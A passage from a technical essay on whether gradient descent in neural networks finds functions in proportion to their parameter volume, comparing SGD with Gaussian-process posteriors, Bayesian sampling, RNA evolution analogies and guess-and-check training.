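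where I is the identity matrix and σ² is a small allowance for error in the fit, which the team set to 0.002. A matrix version of the formula covers all 100 test images together. For the main experiment they drew a million sets of outputs from this distribution, turned each output into a label according to its sign, and counted how often each list of labels came up.

Suppose there is one training input, with label +1, and one test input, both outputs have variance 1, and σ² is negligible. If the covariance between the outputs is 0.9, the formula gives the test output a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19, so it is positive with probability 98%. If the covariance is 0.1, the probability is 54%. So among random wide networks that fit the training input, most give the same label to inputs that the architecture treats as similar.

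This calculation requires the training output to be close to +1, while P_B(f|S) requires only that it be positive. Under the weaker condition, the 98% in the example drops to 86%. It is hard to judge how much this difference matters with 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats training and test labels differently, and they expected the effect to be small.

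The formula suits networks trained on squared error. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the team conditioned on the correct signs instead, which gives a posterior with no closed formula. They used expectation propagation, which approximates the true posterior by a Gaussian. This approximation tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied all the estimates in each experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for a network trained on film reviews. Because of this rescaling, the cross-entropy results are evidence about relative probabilities, and only the squared-error experiments test whether the values themselves match.

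### Even and odd digits

In the main experiment, the team used SGD with squared error to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times and also drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. The mean error on the 100 test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so a network got about two images wrong on average.

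The two samples had 913 functions in common, out of about 10^30 possible ones. These 913 accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, so SGD and the Gaussian process made mostly the same mistakes. For a given function, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

The agreement across 913 functions is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were harder than others by several orders of magnitude, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Multiplying the error rates for each image predicted the probabilities of whole functions well. Ten ambiguous images with independent answers can produce 1,024 functions, so most of the result is that SGD and random wide networks get the same few images wrong about equally often.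 An optimiser with a strong bias of its own might well have failed this test, but the test amounts to roughly ten independent comparisons.

The two distributions also differ. Functions missing from the other sample made up 2.30% of the SGD sample and 0.04% of the Gaussian process sample. The samples were the same size, so these fractions would be about equal if the distributions were the same. SGD produced functions that are rare under the estimated posterior far more often than the posterior predicts. Some of this gap may come from the approximations in P_B and not from the optimiser.

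The team repeated the comparison with other architectures and data. One architecture was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. When the team trained this network to classify images of clothing using squared error, a single function made up over 99% of both samples. When they used cross-entropy instead, adding max-pooling raised the probability of the most common one-error function under both training and the posterior, as we would expect if the architecture determines both.

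The overlap was weaker on other datasets. On film reviews, with only 2,200 training runs, the shared functions accounted for 77.0% of the runs and 54.1% of the Gaussian process samples. On a small set of radar measurements, they accounted for 99.8% of the runs, which used Adam, but only 43.1% of the Gaussian process samples, so more than half of the estimated posterior was on functions that no training run produced.

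### Changing the optimiser

The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with extremely small steps, where each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. On MNIST its mean error was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD. But the functions it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the Gaussian process samples, and it put an unusually large share of its probability on one function with two errors. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the tiny learning rate was responsible. In this network, the functions SGD found were closer to those from random sampling than to those from this idealised gradient descent, even though the Gaussian process was further from SGD in mean error.

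The team then varied the optimiser and batch size, using cross-entropy loss on the same MNIST task. RMSprop, Adadelta and Adagrad are variants of SGD similar to Adam.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Mean test error | With overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Adam, fourfold learning rate | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
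| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |

At a batch size of 128, Adam and Adagrad found individual functions with similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128. Because these comparisons are directly between the optimisers' runs, errors in the estimate of P_B cannot explain the differences.

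Larger batches raised Adam's error. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 brought the error back to about its level at 128, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities in both settings. With squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the error. Overtraining also lowered it and, on average, moved the probabilities closer to the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues call all of these effects second-order. They distinguish between why large networks generalise at all and how tuning makes them generalise better, and the term fits the first question. A random labelling gets about half the images wrong, and only 166,751 of the 10^30 labellings make three errors or fewer, so the difference between 1% and 3% error is small by comparison. That difference matters, however, to anyone choosing between optimisers. Adam's error more than doubled between batches of 32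 and batches of 512, but the posterior P_B is the same in every row of the table, so it cannot match all of them or guide that choice.

The name can also mislead about individual functions, because an effect that looks small on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude can still determine which of two likely functions a run ends at. In the threshold unit, for example, long training eliminated a function whose posterior probability was 1/4.

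### A hundred easy images

A list of 100 answers describes a function only coarsely, because two networks with the same list count as one function even if they disagree on thousands of other images. Mingard and colleagues also tried a separate set of 100 MNIST images and found similar agreement. Much larger sets were infeasible because the probability of each function shrinks exponentially with the number of images, so doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

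If errors on different images stay independent, discrepancies also multiply. Suppose that P_OPT and P_B differ by a factor of two for a function on 100 images, and that each further 100 images doubles the discrepancy. On 10,000 images they then differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The spread of probabilities between different functions grows as well, so a plot on a logarithmic scale might look just as good. But the agreement to within a factor of ten was found on small test sets, and we should not expect it for complete functions.

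The method also works only on easy tasks, because it needs different runs to find the same function. If each image had an independent 2% chance of error, 13% of networks would label all 100 images correctly. At 30%, even the most likely function would have a probability of about 3 in 10^16, and a million runs would almost certainly not produce the same function twice. The team removed the most common words from the film reviews partly so that some functions would recur. They noted that the optimiser's influence may be larger on tasks with higher error, and the agreement did weaken when they used fewer training images or scrambled a fifth of the training labels.

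A million runs also cannot measure functions with probabilities far below one in a million, and the average function has a posterior probability of 10^−30. The team conjecture that SGD follows the posterior at such low probabilities too. This limit hardly matters for typical behaviour, because the shared functions cover nearly 98% of the runs, but it does matter for rare outcomes. If an optimiser made a function with a posterior probability of 10^−20 a trillion times more likely, a million runs would probably not reveal it.

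### Sampling networks of ordinary width

In the seven-input network described earlier, random parameter settings can fit a small training set, so each function's probability can be estimated without an infinite-width approximation. Mingard and colleagues drew ten billion random settings, kept those that gave the right output on 32 of the 128 inputs, and compared the resulting functions with those that SGD found. Functions had similar probabilities under random sampling and SGD for every target function they tried. With cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently favoured the most likely functions by about a factor of two relative to random sampling. That factor is small compared with the range of probabilities, but the most likely function was so dominant that the shift could noticeably change the average error.

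Larger networks require a cleverer way to sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a random walk through parameter space, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The posterior in these studies is softer than P_B, because it penalises training errors without forbidding them. Its density at a parameter setting θ is proportional to

[p(θ) e^(−nL(θ))]^(1/T)

where p is a Gaussian prior, L is the average loss on the n training examples and T is a number called the temperature. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has T = 1. To classify an image, researchers average the predictions of many sampled networks.

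*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that this average did worse than ordinary training. With ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, the average classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2%. The average improved greatly at temperatures below 1/10, which concentrate the samples on parameter settings with high posterior density. If SGD sampled from the posterior, an average over posterior samples should normally do at least as well as a single SGD run, so the result looked like a counterexample.

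They also tested whether SGD's advantage came from its starting weights. They trained a network with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD. Accuracy returned to the level of ordinary SGD. So either the sampling preserved whatever makes SGD's solutions good, or SGD could find it again from where the sampling ended. But the sampler may not have moved far from where SGD left it, so the test doesn't show that the starting weights are irrelevant.

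A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) traced most of the effect to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the CIFAR-10 images, and a posterior that counts each original image once has no clear way to account for these copies. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the earlier team's code without augmentation, the advantage of low temperatures disappeared.

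They then sampled the posterior at T = 1 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact but much slower method. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They compared the posterior average with a single SGD network and with the average of 50 separately trained ones. The table gives each one's accuracy and how often its answers matched those of the posterior average, on ordinary test images and on images corrupted in 16 ways, such as by adding noise. The agreement figures in the top row compare one sampling chain with two others.

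| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Averaging networks improves predictions by itself, so the average of 50 SGD networks is a better test of whether training samples from the posterior than the accuracy of a single one. If training sampled from this posterior, that average should agree with the posterior average about as often as separate sampling chains agree with each other. On ordinary images it nearly did, and part of the remaining gap could come from using only 50 networks. On corrupted images, the agreement was almost seven points lower than between chains, and the trained networks were six points more accurate. One commenter had dismissed the match in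 Mingard's experiments as unsurprising because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. The CIFAR-10 results give this argument some support.

These experiments do not directly measure the gap between P_OPT and P_B, because they compare averaged predictions rather than the probabilities of functions, and they use the soft posterior, whose prior need not match the distribution of starting weights. The chains also failed to mix fully in parameter space, although their predictions mostly agreed. The experiments support Mingard and colleagues on one point. Replacing the Gaussian prior with either of two differently shaped ones left accuracy on film reviews between 86.3% and 86.9%, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the distribution of weights does.

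### Feature learning

In feature learning, training changes the hidden layers so that some units respond to properties useful for the task, such as the presence of a car. The Gaussian process leaves this out, because in the infinite-width limit, conditioning on the training data changes only the distribution of the last layer's weights. The tangent kernel also leaves it out, because the hidden weights barely move.

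In an online discussion of the MNIST results, one sceptic objected to them because of this omission. The sceptic argued that a network trained with SGD can develop a unit that detects cars, while a Gaussian process has to approximate that unit with an enormous weighted sum of random features. The sum may match the unit on the training images but generalise worse, though the sceptic admitted that this was partly conjecture. Under a different scaling of the weights and learning rates, SGD can learn features even at infinite width, so the sceptic inferred that SGD and random sampling work by different mechanisms. The sceptic therefore saw random sampling as a first approximation that will probably fail on harder problems.

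Chris Mingard replied that the Gaussian process was a tool for measuring volumes, not a model of what happens inside the layers. Mingard also argued that feature learning does not affect which functions random sampling produces. Drawing all the layers except the last at random, freezing them, and sampling only the last layer would give the same posterior. If so, real networks need to learn features only because they are too narrow to fit the data otherwise.

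This argument works at infinite width but needs a correction for finite networks. Suppose the hidden layers have two possible settings, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. With A, a random last layer fits the data one time in ten, and with B, one time in a thousand. We can sample the posterior by discarding every network that fails and redrawing all its layers, in which case A turns up 100 times as often as B among the successes. If we instead freeze the hidden layers and redraw only the last one until it fits, A and B turn up equally often, so we are no longer sampling the posterior. The posterior of a finite network therefore favours hidden layers that make the data easier to fit, which is a kind of feature learning. This effect is absent from the Gaussian process, because at infinite width all random hidden layers give the same chance of a fit.

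Neither side claimed to have settled the separate question of whether the posterior favours the same features as SGD. Mingard called the view that SGD needs no special feature learning a conjecture, to be accepted only after a rigorous comparison of the two distributions in finite networks. The sceptic agreed that architecture affects generalisation more than the choice of local optimiser does, but expected using any local optimiser instead of random sampling to have a large effect.

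Mingard proposed that the sensible null hypothesis for untested cases was that architecture is the main source of the bias. This hypothesis is simple, and it had held to first order on small and medium-sized tasks. Another participant knew of no evidence that trained networks outperform the matching Gaussian processes by a wide margin across many tasks, but added that the tasks studied so far were small. The proposal is reasonable for wide, fully connected networks on easy data. But the team had deliberately used wide layers so that the Gaussian process would be accurate, and feature learning should matter least in wide layers. Agreement between those networks and the Gaussian process is therefore weak evidence about narrower networks trained on harder tasks.

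## Why a strong bias could outweigh the optimiser

Gradient descent starts from one random point and follows the local slope of the loss. The procedure makes no explicit use of a function's parameter volume, so its rough agreement with random sampling on MNIST needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues found this agreement and wrote that they would not expect it of an arbitrary learner. They attributed it to how widely the volumes differ between functions. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, an optimiser needs an enormous opposing bias to reach the second one more often.

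### The argument and its condition

The argument has three premises. The parameter volumes of functions that fit a training set differ by many orders of magnitude. Functions with more volume tend to have larger basins of attraction. The optimiser's other biases change the relative probabilities of functions by much smaller factors. If all three are true, P_OPT(f|S) should roughly follow P_B(f|S).

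To compare the sizes of these effects, write r(f) for the ratio P_OPT(f|S) / P_B(f|S). Then

log P_OPT(f|S) = log P_B(f|S) + log r(f)

This equation only restates the definition of r. The claim about networks is that log r(f) varies much less across functions than log P_B(f|S) does.

There is good evidence that the volumes are very uneven. For the task of telling even MNIST digits from odd ones, Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior probabilities of labellings of the 100 test images, choosing 20 labellings at random for each error rate, from 0% to 100%. The logarithm of the probability fell almost in a straight line as the number of errors rose, and they report that such probabilities can span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The estimates are rough. Multiplying the average probability at each error rate by the number of labellings with that rate, then adding up the results, should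 give 1, but it gave about 0.1. This tenfold error hardly matters when the probabilities can span hundreds of orders of magnitude.

There is less evidence about r. The agreement to within a factor of ten on MNIST holds only for functions common enough to appear in both samples, and nearly all of the hundreds of orders of magnitude lie outside that range.

### Ten billion small rivals

Even if log r varies much less than log P_B, training and random sampling can disagree about what a typical network computes. Suppose one function has 0.9 of the posterior probability and ten billion others have 10^−11 each, which adds up to the remaining 0.1. If the optimiser favours each of the others by a factor of 100, their combined weight grows from 0.1 to 10, while the first function's weight stays at 0.9. The first function then has only 0.9/10.9 of the probability, or about 8%, although it is still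 9 × 10^8 times as likely as any single one of the others.

In this example P_B varies by eleven orders of magnitude and r by two, so the condition holds comfortably. After renormalisation, r is about 0.09 for the first function and about 9 for each rival. The disagreement would look modest on a plot of one probability against the other, because every point lies roughly one order of magnitude from the line of perfect agreement. Yet most random networks that fit the data compute the first function, while most trained networks compute one of the rivals.

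The result depends on how many rivals the optimiser favours together:

| Effect of the optimiser on the rivals | Share left to the first function |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Favours 1,000 of them a hundredfold | 90% |
| Favours half of them a hundredfold, disfavours the other half a hundredfold | 15% |
| Favours all of them a hundredfold | 8% |
| Disfavours all of them a hundredfold | 99.9% |

In the third row, the preferences cancel on a logarithmic scale but not in the total, because the favoured half grows from 0.05 to 5 while the other half can shrink by at most 0.05. So even when the points on a plot scatter evenly around the line of agreement, the two methods may not give similar networks.

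Ten billion is a realistic number of alternatives, because there are about 16 billion ways to get exactly seven of 100 test images wrong. Slightly worse labellings therefore always far outnumber the few most accurate ones.

We can repair the condition by stating it for classes of functions, such as the labellings with at most three errors and those with more. The odds between two classes split into a volume term and an optimiser term, as Scherlis and Belrose proposed for regions of parameter space. The posterior predicts which class the optimiser reaches more often if the classes' total volumes differ by more than the optimiser's average preferences between them. The main MNIST experiment passes a partial test of this condition. Functions common to both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs, whereas they would have accounted for few if most runs had ended in one of many individually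 rare functions.

### Volumes and basins of attraction

The idea that basins grow with volume comes from picturing the loss as the height of a landscape. Mingard and colleagues drew a landscape with three valleys, all deep enough to give zero training errors and one far wider than the others. A training run from a random starting point is more likely to begin on a slope that leads into the wide valley. Researchers who study the energy landscapes of molecules have similar intuitions.

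We can prove a small part of this. If training stops as soon as a network fits the data, a run that starts at a fitting function f ends there, so P_OPT(f|S) is at least P(f). The posterior probability of f is P(f)/P(S), so this argument guarantees a fraction P(S) of the posterior probability. For the threshold unit with two weights, P(S) was 1/2, so it guaranteed half. In a realistic task it guarantees practically nothing. For example, the error bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues reported for a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^−620. Almost no run starts at a function that fits the data, and nearly all of each function's basin lies outside the region of parameters that produce that function.

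Basins could grow with volume, but much more slowly. Suppose that, in 1,000 dimensions, function f occupies a ball of radius 1.1 and function g a ball of radius 1, each surrounded by a slope of width 1 from which training descends into the ball. The volume of f is 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, times that of g. The basins have radii of 2.1 and 2, so the basin of f is only 1.05^1000, or about 10^21, times larger. Although f has the larger basin, r, the ratio of basin volume to the function's own volume, is about 10^20 times greater for g.

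This matters when a function has many small regions. If a third function had 10^30 separate balls like g's, its total volume would still be about 10^11 times smaller than f's, but its total basin would be nearly 10^9 times larger, so training would find it far more often. P_OPT can therefore follow P_B only if basins grow almost in proportion to volume, since a mere tendency to grow with it is not enough.

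On MNIST with squared-error loss, training reached functions about as often as the posterior predicts, at least for those that turned up often enough to measure. With larger batches, training reached the most probable functions more often than the posterior predicts, which is the opposite of the departure in the example and lowered the average error.

Another argument for proportionality comes from statistical physics. If gradient descent runs for long enough with a little random noise, equal in all directions, at each step, the parameters settle into a Boltzmann distribution. The probability density at a setting θ is then proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), where T measures the strength of the noise. If the loss includes a suitable penalty on large weights, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior, as in the strong version of the volume hypothesis.

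SGD doesn't satisfy these conditions. Its noise comes from the choice of training examples and is stronger in some directions than in others. Reaching the Boltzmann distribution can also take too long to be practical, and most of the MNIST runs stopped as soon as the network fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged these problems and suggested that evolution is a better analogy, because it doesn't require the search to reach equilibrium.

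### The arrival of the frequent

The analogy uses RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit that biologists write as letters. The chain folds back on itself where letters pair up, and the pattern of pairs is its secondary structure, or shape. Many sequences of letters fold into the same shape. A sequence corresponds to a parameter setting, a shape corresponds to a function, and the rule that maps sequences to shapes corresponds to the parameter-function map.

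This rule is also extremely uneven. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (2021) reports that for RNA chains of 20 letters, the most common shape has ten orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest, and estimates a difference of more than 50 orders of magnitude for chains of 100 letters. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) also reports unevenness in models of protein folding and of self-assembling tiles.

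Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied how this affects evolution. In their model, the population has a fixed size. In each generation the program draws parents with probability proportional to their fitness and copies their sequences, occasionally changing a letter at random. If mutations produce a given shape m times per generation on average, the chance that it has not appeared after t generations is e^(−mt), so the median waiting time is

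t = ln 2 / m

The rate m is roughly proportional to the shape's share of all sequences, so a shape that is a million times rarer takes about a million times longer to appear. Simulations confirmed this inverse relationship over many orders of magnitude, though with considerable scatter for RNA.

Schaper and Louis then let two new shapes compete, both fitter than the population's current one, with the rarer shape the fitter of the two. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when it was far less fit than the rare one, because natural selection cannot favour a shape that has not yet appeared. They called this effect the arrival of the frequent.

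There is evidence for something similar in nature. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (2019) recounts that random sequences of 126 letters fold into shapes whose properties, such as the number of paired stretches, closely match those of natural RNA molecules. The 2021 work also found that random sampling predicts how often different shapes occur in nature, even though it ignores natural selection.

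Applied to training, the idea is that a search finds the functions with the most volume first. This suits experiments that stop training as soon as the network fits the data. But the waiting-time formula assumes random mutations, whereas gradient descent uses the training data to compute the direction of each step. The RNA results therefore make it plausible that a search can favour large volumes without reaching equilibrium, but they don't show whether gradient descent does.

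The RNA model also has exceptions. Some shapes cannot arise through any single mutation from the population's current shape, even though many sequences elsewhere produce them. The equivalent for a network would be a function with a large volume but a small basin. Mingard and colleagues described the analogy as intriguing but in need of further exploration.

### Noisy labels and small training sets

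If training stays close to the posterior because the posterior is uneven, the two should agree less when the posterior is less uneven. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the MNIST training labels, so that the network had to fit wrong labels as well as right ones. They compared SGD with the Gaussian process on 50 correctly labelled test images, again using squared-error loss.

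| Training labels | SGD, mean test error | Gaussian process, mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| 20% randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |

With clean labels, SGD and the Gaussian process were close, and SGD was slightly more accurate. With noisy labels, SGD made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process. SGD found functions that made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's posterior sample, but only 24.3% of SGD's runs ended at those functions. The rest ended at functions that never appeared in the sample.

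This resembles the example with ten billion rivals. SGD's runs averaged nearly seven errors in 50 images, and the Gaussian process averaged about three. There are some 100 million ways to get seven of 50 images wrong and only 19,600 ways to get three wrong, so even if SGD has only a moderate preference for each of the less accurate functions, together they can make up a large share of the runs.

Mingard and colleagues concluded that the weaker bias could no longer overcome the many other influences on training. That explains why SGD could depart from the posterior, but not why it moved towards less accurate functions, when the Gaussian process fitted the same noisy labels and made fewer than half as many errors. The optimiser's own bias, or an error in approximating the posterior, must account for the direction. Besides changing the posterior, noisy labels usually take longer to fit, so the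 network's weights have more time to move away from their initial values.

With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the mean test error fell from 6.65% with 1,000 training images to 3.33% with 5,000, 2.20% with 10,000 and 0.89% with 20,000. Over that range, the most common functions became several orders of magnitude more probable, fewer functions made up 90% of the runs, and P_OPT and P_B agreed noticeably more closely. In a parallel experiment with Adagrad and squared error, functions from the Gaussian process sample covered only about 40% of Adagrad's probability with 1,000 training images.

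Data can make the posterior over lists of answers on the test images more uneven, even though conditioning on a training set leaves the ratio between any two complete functions that fit it unchanged. Each list corresponds to many complete functions, and each extra training image rules out more of the functions behind some lists than behind others, so the gaps between lists grow.

The trend fits the argument, though measuring it by the overlap between samples exaggerates it. When probability is spread over more functions, two finite samples share fewer of them, even if both come from the same distribution. The gap in average error under noisy labels does not have this problem, because comparing averages doesn't require any function to appear in both samples. The gap is therefore clearer evidence that training and the posterior can differ.

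### Weakening the bias in the prior

Noisy labels weaken the bias by changing the data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior instead and kept the learning task the same. This had been difficult in earlier work because the prior of a ReLU network hardly depends on the width of the Gaussian its weights are drawn from.

They used units with the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the width of the weight distribution, σ_w, is small, successive layers make the signals from two different inputs more alike. When it is large, the layers make the signals more different, even if the inputs were nearly identical. Physicists call the first regime ordered, the second chaotic, and the change between them the order–chaos transition.

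The bias disappears in the chaotic limit. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, derives this for networks of infinite width and depth as σ_w goes to infinity. The covariance between the outputs on any two different inputs falls to zero, so each output is independent and equally likely to be either label. Every function on m inputs therefore has the same prior probability, 2^(−m), and the training labels would give no information about the label of any other input.

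The experiments did not reach that limit. The networks had seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units and one binary output, so there were again 2^128 possible functions. The team drew 100 million random parameter settings to estimate the prior at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. They then chose target functions of different complexity and trained 1,000 networks on each, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs and a variant of SGD. Training stopped as soon as a network fitted the training data. The other 64 inputs formed the test set, so 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions fitted the training data.

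On their compression-based scale of complexity, a constant function scores 7 and the most complex functions in their random samples scored about 180.

On simple targets, networks that started with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1. The most common function found with σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while training with σ_w = 8 typically ended at functions more complex than it. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simplicity doesn't help. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, a complexity of about 70 separated all the solutions with σ_w = 1 from the more complex ones with σ_w = 8.

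The team estimated that under the prior at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest had a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14. At σ_w = 1, the prior is close to that of a ReLU network, whose most common function has a probability of around 1%.

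The greater number of complex functions compensates for their lower average prior. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so the number doubles with each extra unit of complexity. The total prior probability of functions of complexity K, P(K), is their number multiplied by their average prior.

At σ_w = 1, the average prior falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity K. P(K) is therefore nearly flat, and random networks cover a wide range of complexities. At σ_w = 8, the average prior falls too slowly to offset that growth, so almost all of the probability belongs to complex functions, even though each one is extremely rare. With 2^128 possible functions, a bias of 25 orders of magnitude is too weak to prevent this.

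SGD did not correct this. If it were strongly biased towards simple functions regardless of the prior, it should have found simple solutions for the simple targets even at σ_w = 8. That it didn't is evidence that, in these networks, the simplicity of trained solutions comes mainly from the prior. The evidence isn't conclusive, because σ_w also sets the starting point of training. Large weights push tanh units close to −1 or 1, where their gradients almost vanish, so SGD may have moved differently through parameter space. The experiment by Das and colleagues on the scale of the initial weights had the same problem.

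Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the results of training without using any information about SGD. A function that disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 10% and m = 64 that is about one in 850. Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of a function is then approximately proportional to

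P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so the team grouped them by complexity. For each value of K, they multiplied P(K) by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of that complexity closest to the target. The prediction matched the main features of the complexities that SGD produced at σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, for several targets and training-set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The 2023 version also reports a separate comparison using squared-error loss, in which a Gaussian process calculation of the posterior closely matched the trained networks.

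These comparisons are coarse, because two methods can produce the same range of complexities and still choose different functions within it. The team also had no theoretical reason to expect the five-function shortcut to work. But the complexity histograms group functions together, so they directly measure the total probability of a class. The example with ten billion rivals shows that this total can shift substantially without the change being visible in plots of individual functions.

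The team found similar trends on larger tasks. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, the error on new images rose as they increased σ_w or added layers, both of which take the network further into the chaotic regime. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. The team couldn't calculate the posterior prediction for systems this large, so the results show that performance changes with the prior but don't test how closely SGD follows that prediction.

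The tanh results also complicate the explanation of the noisy-label experiment. Noisy labels and a larger σ_w both weakened the bias. SGD departed from the posterior with noisy labels, but with a larger σ_w it still produced roughly the complexities that the posterior predicts. Total volumes may explain the difference. At σ_w = 8, complex functions are so numerous that they hold almost all of the prior, and even a strong preference for simple functions might not change the outcome. With noisy labels, accurate and less accurate functions may have more comparable total volumes, so a moderate preference would be enough to shift the average. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the argument requires one class of functions to hold far more total volume than its competitors, whether it contains a few common functions or a vast number of rare ones.

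## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Most of the comparisons so far replaced the true posterior P_B(f|S) with something easier to compute, such as a Gaussian process or a random walk that may not have mixed. With only a few dozen training images, researchers can sample the posterior exactly by drawing random weights until an ordinary network labels every training image correctly. They call this method guess and check.

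Guess and check isolates the architecture's contribution because it has no optimiser, and so no gradients, step sizes or path through parameter space. It uses the training data only to accept or reject each guess. If the accepted networks classify new images better than chance, the reason must be the prior, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. In a ReLU network, the scale of the weights hardly matters, apart from the effect of biases, the constants that units add to their inputs.

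### The number of guesses

Each guess fits the training set with probability P(S), independently of the others, so the search takes 1/P(S) guesses on average. This number grows fast with the size of the training set. If a random network's labels were coin flips, fitting n images from two classes would take 2^n guesses on average, or about 4.3 billion for 32 images. With ten equally likely classes, 32 images would take 10^32 guesses.

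Real networks can do better than coin flips because they tend to give similar images the same label. They can also do worse, because many random networks give every image the same label and so cannot fit a training set that contains both classes. In either case, the method is practical only for tiny tasks. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images, P(S) is estimated at roughly 10^−620, so random guessing would take about 10^620 guesses.

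### Training without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check to argue that generalisation does not require gradient descent. They also gave the volume hypothesis its name. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, using training sets of 2 to 32 images. For each guess, they drew every weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good test performance.

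They reported that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's and much higher than that of linear models. They concluded that the tendency to generalise does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared guessing with SGD only within each bin. They rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing the loss, because the raw loss depends on the scale of the weights. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number brings the raw loss close to zero without changing any answer. In a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that without the bins SGD would perform "much much better", because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

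Guessing and SGD can match in every loss bin and still differ greatly overall. Suppose that networks with low loss average 95% accuracy and networks with high loss average 80%, whichever method found them. If 5% of guessed networks and 95% of SGD networks have low loss, guessing averages 80.75% and SGD 94.25%. A match within bins would be informative, since it would mean that volume alone favours good solutions among networks with equally low loss. But it would leave out the optimiser's part in reaching a low loss, because each bin holds loss constant. The team's conference slides (2023) also plot the best accuracy in any bin for the CIFAR-10 task, regardless of how rarely guesses land in that bin.

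For larger training sets of up to 1,000 images, they used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search picks a random parameter, moves it by a fixed step, and shortens the step when no parameter gives an improvement. Random greedy search adds Gaussian noise to all the parameters and keeps the change if the loss falls. Both methods generalised about as well as SGD. Chiang says in the talk that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, which is right, because both methods move downhill on the loss from a starting point. The results show that a search can generalise without computing gradients, but not that it samples by volume.

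### Starting weights that stall SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent match to the starting weights. In their main test, they trained LeNets on 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s, and measured accuracy on all 2,008 test images of those digits. For each method and weight distribution, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted the training set. SGD ran for 60 passes through the data with a batch size of 2, a fixed learning rate and no data augmentation or weight decay.

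With weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], as in the earlier work, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guessing 82.8%. Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, scales each layer's weights according to the number of inputs per unit. With it, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing's accuracy stayed about the same.

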